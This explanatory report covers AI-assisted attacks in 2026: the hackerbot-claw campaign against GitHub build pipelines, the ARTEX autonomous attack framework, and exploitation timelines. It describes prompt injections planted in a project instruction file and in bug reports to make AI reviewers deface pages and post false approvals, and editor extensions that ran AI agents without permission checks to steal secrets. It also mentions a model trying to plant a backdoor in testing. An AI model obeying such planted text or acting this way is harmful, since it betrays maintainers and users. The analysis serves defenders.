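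VulnCheck knows of attacks on only 2 of the 442 flaws that Anthropic has published so far, or 0.45%. For all the AI-discovered flaws in its report on the first half of the year, the rate was 14 of 1,061, or 1.3%, roughly the same as for vulnerabilities in general. Aviv Nahum, who runs the security company Above Security, told Todd that attackers choose flaws for their reachability, cost and value, so most flaws are never attacked, whoever finds them. These rates cover only published flaws, most of which already have a fix. They don't measure the danger from the thousands that Anthropic has found but not yet reported, which an attacker could find independently, as Aisle did with the one in OpenSSL.

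## The hackerbot-claw attacks on GitHub build pipelines

Project Glasswing searched for flaws inside programs, but attackers can also target the pipeline that builds a program, because it holds passwords and keys and determines what users receive. In late February 2026, the GitHub account hackerbot-claw attacked the pipelines of at least seven projects on GitHub, the website where most open-source projects keep their code. One of them was Trivy, a scanner that thousands of other pipelines run to check software for known flaws. Three weeks later, attackers used Trivy to steal secrets from the pipelines that ran it.

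### How an outsider's code reaches a project's secrets

Anyone can open a pull request on a public project. The pipeline usually tests it before a maintainer reads it, so a stranger's code runs on a machine set up for the project. GitHub's ordinary setting makes this fairly safe by withholding the project's secrets (passwords, keys and access tokens) from these runs.

Some automated jobs need more rights, for example to label a pull request. GitHub has another setting that runs these jobs with the project's own permissions and secrets. The security company Snyk calls this setting a known risk. If the job fetches the stranger's version of the code and runs any part of it, that code can read the secrets and send them elsewhere.

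An attacker can sometimes get a pipeline to run their commands without changing any code. Some pipelines insert the name of a file or branch (a named line of changes) into a command. The attacker chooses that name and can write it so that the machine runs part of it as a command.

Automated tools can detect both mistakes. BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* reports that the company's scanner flagged Trivy's pipeline on 29 November 2025, three months before the attack. *Hackerbot-Claw* (Cohen, 2026) says that a comment in Trivy's settings claimed outsiders' code never ran there. The comment was wrong, because the job loaded one of its components from the outsider's copy.

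### Seven projects in four days

Somebody created the hackerbot-claw account on 20 February. According to its profile, it ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The profile also included a request for cryptocurrency donations and a description of an index of 47 patterns of unsafe pipeline settings. The attacks began on 27 February. *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) is an early account written for StepSecurity, a company that sells pipeline protection. Cohen, whose analysis for Pillar Security appeared two days later, is more cautious about which attacks succeeded.

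| Project | Sharma | Cohen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| awesome-go, a directory of software in the Go language | Attacker's code ran and stole an access token | Same |
| Akri, a project hosted by CNCF | Attacker's code ran | Same |
| Trivy | Full takeover | Full takeover |
| Microsoft's AI Discovery Agent | Code probably ran | Unconfirmed |
| Datadog's infrastructure scanner | Code probably ran | Unconfirmed |
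| RustPython, a version of the Python language | Code partly ran | Not covered |
| Ambient Code's platform | AI reviewer refused | Same |

Sharma's article gives three totals for the projects breached: at least four, five, and at least six. Cohen confirms three of six. One of the other three was Datadog, a monitoring company, and Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper have since confirmed in *When an AI agent came knocking* that the attacker ran a command in its pipeline. The attacker's code therefore ran in at least four projects. The total is five if RustPython is counted, where an encoding error stopped the attack partway, and six if the Microsoft attack also worked.

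The token from awesome-go would have let its holder change one of the most popular projects on GitHub. It expired after about an hour, and Cohen could not determine whether anyone had used it.

At Datadog, an AI system that screens every pull request raised an alert 33 seconds after the first malicious one arrived, but the pipeline had already tried to run the attacker's command at 17 seconds. That attempt failed. A second pull request 18 minutes later succeeded, and the attacker added a harmless change on a separate branch. Limits on permissions contained the attack. Datadog's rules for all its projects prevented the attacker from altering the main code or the releases, and the job had no critical secrets to steal.

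### The February takeover of Trivy

Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, had given the project's automation account an access token that worked across many of its projects. In *20 Days Later*, Proulx (2026) counted at least 33 automated workflows that used the token. Anyone who stole it from one badly configured job could therefore do much more than that job required.

The times below make it unlikely that hackerbot-claw committed the theft, although early reports blamed it. Most of the times come from Trivy's audit logs, which Robert reproduces in *Trivy wiped out after a supply chain attack by an AI bot*.

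| Time (UTC) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 27 February, 00:18 | An account named MegaGame10418 opens a malicious pull request and closes it about a minute later |
| 27 February, 12:01 | Somebody starts using the stolen token |
| 28 February, 03:17 | hackerbot-claw opens its own pull request |
| 28 February, 03:47 | hackerbot-claw defaces the project's front page |
| 1 March, 00:14 | Somebody starts deleting Trivy's releases with a script |
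| 1 March, 00:27 | Somebody renames the project and puts an empty one in its place |

The misuse of the token began 15 hours before hackerbot-claw arrived. A Trivy maintainer at first thought that both accounts belonged to one attacker, but Aqua later found in its post-mortem that hackerbot-claw behaved differently from the other intruder. Rami McCarthy of the security company Wiz cites this finding on his site *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026) and labels the claim that hackerbot-claw compromised Trivy "false".

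That label goes a little too far, since hackerbot-claw did get in. Sharma found in Trivy's build logs that its code had run, and Proulx found that Trivy's automation account had created branches with hackerbot-claw's usual emoji name. Most likely, two intruders used the same vulnerability 27 hours apart, and the first did most of the damage.

hackerbot-claw left a message claiming that it had revoked the stolen token to protect the project. A job that depended on the token did start failing that morning and kept failing until the evening of 1 March. Proulx takes this as a sign that Aqua had replaced the token, but it would also fit the bot's claim. In either case, whoever deleted the releases during that period probably had another working credential.

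Cohen says the intruder deleted 97 releases. Hirschberg's *When Your Friend's House Burns Down Twice* (2026) and SafeDep's *Trivy Supply Chain Compromise* both say 178, although all three sources give the same range of versions. Cohen also says the whole takeover happened within 45 minutes on 28 February, which conflicts with the audit logs. Pipelines that downloaded Trivy from GitHub stopped working until Aqua restored the project on 1 March.

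The intruder also published two malicious versions of Trivy's extension for a code editor. They launched up to five AI coding agents on the developer's computer, with permission checks turned off, and told the agents to collect passwords and keys and send them out. The first version, which appeared on 27 February, before hackerbot-claw's pull request, presented this as a compliance investigation. The second was designed to create public reports on victims' accounts, but researchers found none. Nobody has published the number of installations.

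### The March attack through Trivy

Aqua announced the break-in on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but some old ones kept working. On 19 March, attackers released a malicious version of Trivy. They also altered the component that more than 10,000 GitHub workflows use to run Trivy.

Pipelines usually request such a component by a version label. Anyone with permission to change the project can move a label to different code (Microsoft, 2026). The attackers moved 76 of the component's 77 labels (Proulx and Hirschberg count 75 of 76). Each pipeline that used a moved label ran the attackers' code the next time it started, although nobody had edited its settings.

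The code stole whatever secrets it could find, then ran the real scan, so users saw the usual results. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) says the altered component stayed available for about 12 hours and the malicious program for about three. The attackers got back in on 22 March, when they published two more malicious versions and made some of Aqua's internal projects public. Aqua found no sign that they had reached its commercial products, which it builds separately.

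According to Hirschberg, the attackers used stolen tokens to infect 47 packages on npm, the main library of JavaScript code. According to its *Trivy Security Incident*, the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts hundreds of open-source projects, responded to the attack by disabling a category of outside components it had previously allowed. It accepted that this might break some of its projects' builds.

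Aqua describes the March attack as a continuation of the February break-in. The malicious code contained the name of a criminal group, TeamPCP, and resembled the group's earlier work. Flare's *Unmasking TeamPCP, King of Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2026) reports that police arrested two alleged operators in August. The official description of the incident, reproduced in Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634*, suggests that the attackers could have kept their access by using a credential that still worked to steal the new ones as Aqua issued them.

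None of this evidence connects hackerbot-claw to TeamPCP. It is unclear whether MegaGame10418 belonged to the group or passed the token on. Since that account had probably stolen the token a day before hackerbot-claw arrived, the March attack could well have happened without the bot.

Trivy was a valuable target because many pipelines ran it automatically, often with access to secrets. During the March attack, a pipeline could pass its security scan while the scanner was stealing the pipeline's passwords. An AI testing agent that reads all of a company's code and proposes fixes needs at least as much access, and a stranger can also try to influence it through the text it reads.

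### Attempts to mislead AI reviewers

Ambient Code used Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, to review pull requests. On 28 February, hackerbot-claw tried prompt injection, which means planting text in what an AI system reads so that it follows an outsider's instructions. The bot proposed a new version of the file that holds Claude Code's project instructions, with directions to alter the project's front page and post a false approval.

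The reviewer recognised the attack within 82 seconds, refused and posted a warning. Twelve minutes later, hackerbot-claw tried again with milder wording that resembled an ordinary project policy. The reviewer refused again, in a review that took 89 seconds and cost 39 cents.

Sharma calls this the only defence that held in the campaign, but Datadog's limits on permissions also held. Ambient Code had a second safeguard. Its settings were unsafe in several ways and let any GitHub user start a review that had permission to change the code. But the reviewer could use only a few commands for reading and commenting, so the planted instructions would probably have failed to change the code even if the model had obeyed them.

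hackerbot-claw also planted instructions in two bug reports to another Datadog project, where a Claude model assigns reports to teams. The model refused both times. Four refusals in four attempts are encouraging, but a model that attackers can occasionally mislead would usually produce the same result. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's own estimates:

| Model | Attempts | Chance that at least one succeeds |
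| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 21.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 40.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 58.4% |

If each attempt on Opus 4.6 had the same independent chance p of success, then 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.217, so p is about 0.24%. Hamsen and colleagues count more than 10,000 public workflows that use Anthropic's GitHub tool. At that rate, one attempt on each would succeed about 24 times. This estimate is rough because newer models may resist better and attacks vary in strength, but an attacker who can try thousands of projects with little effort doesn't need a high success rate.

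Researchers have had more success against AI coding agents on developers' computers, which also read code from strangers. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) describes a demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN security programme, in which an apparently clean project exposed a computer running Claude Code to takeover. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports eight flaws that let a project run commands through seven such agents. Four of the flaws had no fix at publication. The flaws were in how the agents handled a project's settings, so a model that spots suspicious instructions well might not prevent the attack. An AI reviewer in a pipeline could face similar risks, but these tests did not measure them.

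### How autonomous the attacker was

Sharma accepted the account's description of itself as an autonomous agent. Cohen also called autonomy highly likely in the summary of an article, but concluded later in the article that a person chose the targets and used a language model to carry out the attacks.

The best evidence of automation is speed. In one case, hackerbot-claw uploaded its first change 11 seconds after copying a project. At awesome-go, it stole the token 11 minutes after confirming that its code ran. But an ordinary script could explain the 11 seconds, and a person with prepared code could manage the 11 minutes.

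Cohen's evidence for a human operator is also indirect. Somebody manually started 10 of the 69 runs that updated the account's public profile, in four sessions that appeared to fall within working hours. This shows that a person maintained the profile, but not that the person directed each attack. Cohen also points to the choice of famous projects and the softer second attempt on the AI reviewer, but a language model could have made both decisions. Sharma and Cohen also disagree about the first four pull requests to awesome-go, which Sharma reads as failed attacks and Cohen reads as deliberate probes.

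All of this is consistent with a person setting up the campaign and stepping in occasionally. Proof would require the agent's own records, and the claim that it ran on Opus 4.5 comes only from its profile. By the summer, stronger models could sustain such an attack. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the model spent 34 hours trying to plant a backdoor in a real project.

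### Published safeguards

The table lists the main published recommendations and the attacks each addresses. It draws on Hamsen and colleagues, Hirschberg, Proulx and Sharma, and on BoostSecurity's *AquaSecurity's Trivy Supply Chain Compromise Incident Response Guide* (2026).

| Safeguard | Where it would have helped, or did |
| --- | --- |
| Run outsiders' code only where it cannot reach secrets | Trivy and awesome-go in February |
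| Never let an outsider's text become part of a command | Microsoft, Datadog and RustPython |
| Let only project members start jobs by posting a comment | Akri, Microsoft and Datadog |
| Give each job only the permissions and secrets it needs | Contained the attack on Datadog |
| Use credentials that expire quickly | Trivy's stolen token |
| After a break-in, revoke every credential before issuing new ones | Trivy in March |
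| Pin outside components to an exact version of their code | Pipelines that ran Trivy in March |
| Limit which outside addresses a pipeline can contact | Every project where hackerbot-claw's code ran |

For AI reviewers, Hamsen and colleagues also recommend recent models, access to only a few named tools and files, and a separate step for anything that needs a secret. They advise checking the model's output as carefully as a stranger's input.

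Pinning means requesting a component by the hash of its exact code instead of by a movable label. It would have protected most of the pipelines that ran Trivy in March, but it has gaps. The attackers pinned a component in Trivy's release process to a forged version, which made the change look like good practice. A pinned component can also load an unpinned one. GCVE's *GHSA-69fq-xp46-6x23* warns that people who had pinned an old version of the Trivy component could still have received malicious code this way. Pinning also delays security fixes until somebody updates the pin, though automated tools can propose the update.

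Limits on outgoing traffic would have stopped hackerbot-claw's code from contacting the web domain it depended on. Sharma recommends such limits, though this may reflect a commercial interest, since StepSecurity sells a product that imposes them. The March malware had a way around them. If it couldn't reach the attackers' server, it tried to upload the stolen secrets to a new public project on the victim's own GitHub account, and most GitHub pipelines have to allow traffic to GitHub.

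Attacks on pipelines continued through the autumn. Owen (2026), in *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means*, reports that on 1 September somebody posted hidden commands to 61 public projects, mostly within 43 minutes. Researchers found evidence in only two cases that the commands ran. Attackers with stolen accounts did far better. The Hacker News' *Credential-Stealing GitHub Actions Workflows Planted in Tens of Thousands of Repositories* (2026) describes a campaign in October that used more than 500 accounts. In another campaign, an attacker used 4,837 stolen accounts to plant code that ran in at least 1,806 projects, according to The Hacker News' *Attacker Used 4,837 Hijacked GitHub Accounts to Run a CI Secret Stealer* (2026). Keeping outsiders' code away from secrets does little to stop an attacker who has logged in as a project member.

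## ARTEX: an open-source penetration tester used in real intrusions

ARTEX is an AI penetration tester that appeared on GitHub in July 2026. Attackers could use it unmodified, unlike the security tool in the Trivy case, because breaking into a network takes much the same steps with or without the owner's permission. Criminals and spies were using it within weeks. Its developer withdrew it on 8 October, but copies kept spreading, and by late November thousands were online.

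### A harness that works with many models

An operator gives ARTEX a target and a goal in ordinary language, and has little to do after that. *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), an analysis by the networking company Cisco's security research group, Talos, describes a planner agent that splits the goal into tasks, worker agents that carry them out with security tools, and a shared record of what they find. Many earlier agents failed because they lost track of passwords and routes. The shared record should help with this, and Incalmo had a similar one.

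ARTEX is a harness with no language model of its own. It sends requests to whichever outside model the operator chooses, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT or DeepSeek. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (13 November 2026) reports that Chinese models are the most common on the attackers' copies that researchers have examined, with DeepSeek's Flash models well ahead. According to the FBI, this is because these models are capable enough and relatively cheap, and they show no sign of refusing when the operator presents the work as penetration testing.

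Anthropic expects the harness to become what distinguishes dangerous attackers from others. Its example is an espionage campaign it disrupted in November 2025. The operators used about as many techniques as medium-risk attackers, but had an agent to link the techniques. If Anthropic is right, publishing a good harness gives anyone the part that used to take engineering skill. Booz Allen's test of 18 models also supports Anthropic's view.

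### From release to withdrawal

The developer, who used the name Autumn-27, said ARTEX was for authorised tests within an agreed scope. The FBI and Cisco Talos date the release to July, but *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) gives August. The FBI also says the project collected 1,500 to 2,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on GitHub within ten weeks. The withdrawal came ten weeks after 30 July, so a release at the very end of July might explain the disagreement.

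According to the FBI, various attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August. Cisco Talos says most were criminals after money or groups linked to China. Some state-linked attackers already had something similar. In June, testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) described a suspected Chinese group that used several agents together to find and confirm flaws during a campaign against Asian technology firms.

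On 8 October, after reports of abuse, the developer removed the project and denied responsibility for any crimes committed with it. An English translation appeared on GitHub the same day, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026).

The best-documented campaign began nine days later. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) attributes it to a China-linked group that the security company calls Vapor Panda, which ran ARTEX with DeepSeek and a second commercial model. The group's targets over 11 days included foreign ministries on several continents, telecommunications providers, and American semiconductor and defence companies.

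Headlines about this campaign usually give the number of targets, more than 200, rather than the number of successful break-ins. Red Code's *Chinese hackers use ARTEX AI in automated attacks against 200 orgs* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike confirmed at least nine break-ins, or about 4% of the targets. The true number may be higher. The rest of the activity included password guessing and scans for exposed credentials.

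Even nine would be a serious result for 11 days' work. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) lists extensive intrusions at two Latin American foreign ministries, a probable one at a third, and a break-in at an interior ministry in the Middle East. It notes that no government or victim had confirmed CrowdStrike's findings. CrowdStrike learned so much because the attackers' server intermittently exposed their tools, target files and the agents' transcripts, and campaigns run by more careful operators would be harder to see.

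### The FBI's figures

News reports most often repeat three figures from the FBI notice. Some intrusions went from initial targeting to administrator-level access in under three hours. Criminals who attacked South Korean financial institutions stole personal information on about 67,000 people. In a third case, attackers compromised customers of the backup service ConnectWise Cloud Backup and could then reach more than 2,250 tenants, the separate accounts of downstream organisations.

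The three-hour figure describes only some intrusions, so it does not show how long a typical one takes. The attackers could reach 2,250 tenants, but the FBI does not say that they stole data from all of them. The notice cites the same source for both figures, so it does not independently confirm them.

The damage inside the US government is less clear. CISA, the agency that protects civilian federal networks, reported "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026). It declined to say how many federal agencies were affected, according to *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026). The article also mentions recent cyber incidents at the departments of Defense, Treasury and Justice, but CISA's alert names no victims,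 so those incidents are not evidence of what ARTEX can do.

A second FBI notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), followed on 5 December. Its title may sound more alarming than it should, because a presidential order directs the FBI to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The notice dates AI-enabled campaigns to "at least October 2026", but such attacks began earlier, since the first notice gives an August date and the June testimony also describes earlier attacks.

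### The price of a campaign

Operators pay for the outside model by the token, and researchers have reported how many tokens some attacks used. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) reports that Vapor Panda's agents read about 1.4 billion tokens for planning alone in one intrusion. The headline of Antipov (2026), an article about Check Point's research on ARTEX, gives a much larger figure and suggests a poor return: *36 миллиардов токенов и три полезных сертификата. Хакеры узнали настоящую цену ИИ* ("36 billion tokens and three useful certificates. Hackers have learned the true price of AI").

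The cost of these tokens depends heavily on the model. At an assumed 10 cents per million tokens, the planning would have cost $140 and the 36 billion tokens $3,600. At $1 per million, the costs would be $1,400 and $36,000. Even $1,400 would buy only about 23 hours of a professional tester's time at the $60 an hour in Lin and colleagues' experiment. Waste on this scale would bother a small criminal group more than a government, and it helps explain why attackers prefer inexpensive models.

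### New speed, familiar methods

CISA says that tools like ARTEX do not change the methods attackers use or the vulnerabilities they target. The attackers still relied on stolen passwords, weak settings and web applications with well-known kinds of flaw, but they could try more of them, faster, against more organisations at once.

The security company TrustedSec, whose staff carry out penetration tests, calls this "volume of fire". Its *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire* argues that the tools get in through persistence rather than new exploits. A human attacker has limited time and tends to focus on the most promising systems, but an agent can also examine an old supplier portal or a forgotten staff application. The FBI says ARTEX is particularly good at finding and exploiting such neglected systems. An organisation that has carefully tested its main website may therefore still be an easy target.

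All this activity is noisy, and *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026) describes attackers as trading stealth for speed. The confirmed intrusions show that noisy agents can sometimes succeed against real organisations, which laboratory tests had left open. These intrusions don't show how often monitoring stopped an attack, because blocked attempts rarely become public.

An alarm helps only if the response comes in time. Cisco Talos warns that people may be unable to assess and contain an intrusion as fast as these tools operate. In its December notice, the FBI recommends that organisations set systems to revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected machines automatically, and have staff review the decision afterwards. A false alarm would then cut off a legitimate user or machine, but this usually does less harm than waiting three hours.

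ARTEX runs on the attacker's server, so defenders won't find a copy of it on a victim's machine. According to The Hacker News, the security company ReversingLabs analysed 184 versions that operators had built from 11 modified copies of the project, and found agents replacing blocked addresses within minutes. Lists of known attackers' addresses are therefore less useful. Defences that react to behaviour, such as an unusual burst of login attempts, should work against several of these tools at once.

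The evidence that ARTEX helps unskilled attackers is thinner. The FBI says that people with minimal expertise can use it for complex attacks, and *Inside ARTEX* (2026), a study by the Israeli security company Check Point, found that agents often needed very little human involvement once they had a goal. But the most detailed case doesn't involve beginners. Vapor Panda has been active since 2021, and Trent describes a human operator who directed several teams of agents. For such a group, ARTEX mainly saved labour. A beginner might use it to get into a poorly defended company but not know what to do there.

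### What 8,427 consoles measure

Operators control ARTEX through a web page called a console. Researchers can recognise this page and count the consoles visible on the internet. Their counts differ because they cover different periods and because some include consoles that have since disappeared.

| Count | Number | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Check Point, published 5 November | 2,557 | Systems that had hosted ARTEX at some point |
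| Check Point, same study | 1,608 | Systems live and publicly reachable at the time |
| FBI, early November | Over 1,600 | Publicly exposed consoles |
| Intezer, 1 June to 24 November | 8,427 | Every address where a console appeared |
| Intezer, same data | 7,596 | Addresses where one first appeared after the withdrawal |
| Intezer, final week | About 4,200 | Consoles online that week |

The FBI's "over 1,600" agrees with Check Point's 1,608. The larger numbers from Intezer, another security company, don't conflict with either, because Intezer's count ran for almost three more weeks, when 900 to 1,300 new consoles were appearing each week.

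The Hacker News, which reports Intezer's figures, warns that a console is counted twice if it moves to another server. This could greatly inflate the count, because half of the consoles disappeared from their address within eight days. An operator who moved every eight days would appear as about six consoles in the 47 days between the withdrawal and the end of the count. The 4,200 consoles online in the final week are therefore a better guide to the number of active users than the full count of 8,427, since fewer would have moved within a single week.

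Many of the consoles belong to researchers and lawful testers, and nobody can tell from the outside which ones. The count also misses consoles behind firewalls, so the FBI expects the true total to be significantly higher. The count may therefore overstate or understate the number of users, and it doesn't measure the number of criminals or attacks.

ARTEX was already spreading quickly when its developer withdrew it. Fewer than ten new consoles a week appeared in August, but there were 831 in total by the withdrawal, so most must have appeared from September onwards, at an average of roughly 150 a week. News coverage then made it famous. On 20 November, a week after the FBI's first notice, the English copy was gaining a new fork, or separate copy of the project, about every two minutes. The Hacker News writes that the withdrawal had the opposite of its intended effect. It clearly failed to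 stop the spread, but there is little reason to think it caused it.

### PentAGI, Cairn and a fully automated attack

ARTEX is the most popular of several similar tools. *ARTEX and Friends*, published by Google Threat Intelligence Group with Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, on 30 October 2026, called them "agentic offensive frameworks", and CISA adopted the term. Google had reported only a month earlier that the most advanced attackers were beginning to move from simple prompts to agents.

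In its next report, on 16 November, Google described attackers using two other open-source frameworks, PentAGI and Cairn. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the targets were an American aerospace organisation and organisations across Asia. Like ARTEX, PentAGI gives its operator a web page that shows the progress of an attack. Cisco Talos found more than 700 reachable copies of PentAGI in mid-November, fewer than half the number of live ARTEX consoles Check Point had found about a week earlier. PentAGI and Cairn were both in use before ARTEX, so attackers would have had tools of this kind even without it.

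Other attackers build their own tools. The main case in Google Threat Intelligence Group's November report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), is a system that Google named "exploit_agent". It watches widely used software for new fixes, works out which flaw each fix corrects, writes an exploit and runs it without human approval. The operators wrote comments in Russian, and data on their server suggested they were targeting French media, entertainment and education websites.

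Google believes this was the first attack with no person involved at any stage of the intrusion. Three days earlier, Cisco Talos had written that it had seen frameworks automate the whole chain of an attack, so whether this was the first depends on what counts as full automation. Google's case is stronger on one point, because exploit_agent also worked out which flaws to use by itself, while Vapor Panda's operator was still giving directions.

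Automation also produces many useless exploits. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days of a 21 October fix for two flaws in PHP, a language that many websites run on. Most of them didn't work, and Google thinks AI probably wrote them. But Google also counted 22 exploited zero-days in August, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. ARTEX can hardly explain that rise, since almost nobody had installed it by then.

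### Whether to publish such tools

Security researchers have long published tools that attackers can also use, arguing that defenders need to test themselves with realistic attacks. TechSpot's *FBI says hackers are using an autonomous AI tool* (2026) notes that security teams use platforms like ARTEX to probe their own defences. The FBI's December notice gives some support to the argument for realistic testing. It says that occasional penetration tests measure resilience only against attackers who work at human speed, and suggests automated testing to find attack routes before attackers do.

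A free tool matters most to organisations that can't easily get anything better. A small company might wait weeks for Anthropic's Red Team Access, but it could download ARTEX and test its own network the same day. TrustedSec recommends running these frameworks to learn where defences interrupt them, but warns that an installed framework is another system attackers could target. Vapor Panda's exposed server is an example of this danger.

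Publishing a tool like ARTEX makes more difference to people who couldn't have built one than to the most capable attackers. The group in the June testimony, the operators of exploit_agent and a China-linked group that Google saw building its own framework didn't need ARTEX.

But an attacker can use a new tool on the day of its release, while a defender has to learn it, run it, triage the results and install the fixes, which can take months. Coordinated disclosure gives a supplier time to fix a single flaw, but anyone can publish, without notice, a tool that exploits thousands of flaws. Early access for vetted testers would have given some organisations a head start, as Glasswing did for Mozilla, but it would have done little for those with nobody to make repairs.

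It is hard to judge whether ARTEX has done more good than harm, because most of the benefits go unreported. A company that fixes a flaw after testing itself with ARTEX has no reason to announce it, while a breached ministry makes the news. Still, criminals were abusing ARTEX within weeks of its release, and the developer's condition that it be used only with permission did nothing to stop them. That is a strong reason to release complete attack systems more cautiously than the scanners and single-purpose tools that came before them.

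### Withdrawal and refusals

A developer can't recall an open-source project once people have copied it. ARTEX survives in modified copies, translations and archives, and the FBI also mentions a commercial version called ARTEX PRO. Removing the original could have deprived users of updates, but other people now maintain the copies. GitHub could delete those too, which would make them harder for newcomers to find, but groups like Vapor Panda would probably keep their own.

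Intervening at the outside model is more promising, because ARTEX can do little without one. A company that hosts a model can see the requests, refuse them and close the account. If every provider refused as consistently as Anthropic's public models do, ARTEX's operators would have to find another way to run it.

Attackers can already get around refusals in two ways. They can choose a provider that doesn't refuse, which the FBI gives as one reason for DeepSeek's popularity, or they can run a downloadable model on their own machines, where no company sees the requests. The operators of exploit_agent combined leading commercial models with ones they hosted themselves. Refusals by Anthropic and OpenAI therefore push attackers towards weaker models without stopping them. This protection lasts only while the weaker models stay well behind, and Kimi K3 was only months behind Mythos Preview.

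A model also receives the same requests in an authorised test as in a crime, and an attacker can claim to have the owner's permission. A provider can tell the two apart only by checking who the customer is and which systems they are allowed to test. If anyone can download the model, no provider is in a position to check.

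## How quickly flaws are exploited and patches installed

The operators of exploit_agent watched for new fixes because a fix, or patch, shows attackers where the flaw was. Its release can put owners in more danger until they install it. The added danger depends on how soon attacks begin and how long owners take to install the patch.

### What minus seven days means

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts the mean time to exploit at an estimated −7 days for 2025, down from −1 day in 2024 and 63 days in 2018. Mandiant counts from the day the patch comes out, so a negative mean indicates that, on average, the first known attack came before the patch.

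A few very early attacks can produce such a mean even when most attacks come after the patch. In this invented example, each patch comes out on day 0.

| Flaw | First attack | Would a patch installed on day 3 have come first? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Day −40 | No |
| B | Day −25 | No |
| C | Day 4 | Yes |
| D | Day 10 | Yes |
| E | Day 16 | Yes |

The five numbers have a mean of −7 but a median of 4. An owner who installed every patch within three days would have been ahead of the attackers in three of the five cases.

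The mean can also change long after the patches come out. If attackers first use a sixth flaw on day 200, the mean rises from −7 to 27.5. Exploitation therefore looks faster in recent years than it is, because late attacks on those years' flaws have not happened yet. StackHawk (2026), a security company, acknowledges this bias but argues that it can only pull a figure towards zero, whereas in this example it makes a positive mean negative.

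Google's average time to exploitation for 2023 was five days. prog.world's *Zero-day vulnerabilities in real attacks* reports that the analysts excluded 15 flaws with unusually late first attacks, and that including them raised the mean to 47 days. Only two of the 15 took more than six months, too few to raise the mean that much if it covered all 138 flaws in the study. The average therefore probably left out many of the zero-days, and part of its later fall below zero may come from counting them.

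### Which flaws the figure describes

Time to exploit can be measured only for flaws that attackers are known to have used, and these are a small minority. *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026), a study by Qualys, which sells vulnerability management tools, reports that CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws had 1,517 entries in February 2026, or about one in 200 of the 315,354 published vulnerabilities. The existence of a public exploit is a poor guide to which flaws attackers will use. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* (2024) reports that 72% of the 2023 flaws with a public exploit had no known attack.

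CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* notes that some of the dates are also estimates, because victims often don't disclose when an attack began, or give only the month or quarter. Different ways of choosing and counting flaws give very different results for the same year.

| Source | Measure | Result for 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mandiant | Mean time from patch to first attack | −7 days (estimate) |
| ZeroDayClock | Median time from public notice to first evidence of attack | 0 days |
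| ZeroDayClock | Mean of the same times, without the most extreme 10% | 21 days |
| Rapid7 | Median time until CISA listed the flaw as exploited | 5 days |
| Rapid7 | Mean time until CISA listed the flaw as exploited | 28.5 days |
| Flashpoint | Average time to exploit | 44 days |

ZeroDayClock's figures come from its *Independent Reproducibility Guide*, which explains how to recalculate them from public data. The others come from Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* and TechRadar's *Forget zero-days*, which covers research by the security company Flashpoint. The sources also disagree about whether most attacks come before or after the patch. In Google's 2023 sample, 97 of the 138 exploited flaws (70%) were zero-days. Flashpoint found that less than 20% of the exploited flaws it had tracked over four years were zero-days.

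All four sources report that attacks have been starting sooner. AI is unlikely to explain most of the change, since much of it came before models could write reliable exploits. Mandiant does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. A rise in zero-days can't explain the change either. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025.

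A patch released after the first attack is still useful. Time to exploit measures only when the first known attacker used a flaw, and others often follow. Mandiant describes a flaw in SAP NetWeaver, a business software platform, that at least four groups probably used before the April 2025 patch and six more used afterwards. At least two groups used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint before the July patches, and three more used it later. An owner who patched promptly could still have kept out the later groups, provided no earlier group had already got in.

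### What a patch tells attackers

Suppose the next version of the online shop's photo page adds the missing check on who is requesting a photo. Someone who compares the two versions can see the new check and work out what the old version lacked. This is easy with open-source software, because the code and its changes are public. With other software, people can compare the finished programs, but that takes more skill.

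A patch reveals the flaw it fixes, even if the supplier says nothing about it. According to StackHawk, Google found that among flaws first attacked after a patch was released, 12% were attacked within a day, 29% within a week and 56% within a month.

Much of this variation comes from how hard the exploit is to write. Help Net Security contrasts two flaws from 2023. Attackers used a login flaw in a WordPress payment add-on soon after an exploit became public. They took much longer to start using a memory error in Fortinet's firewall software, which also required defeating several built-in protections, despite immediate publicity and public exploits. Owners of such systems have had extra time to patch because few people could exploit such flaws, and AI could eliminate that extra time.

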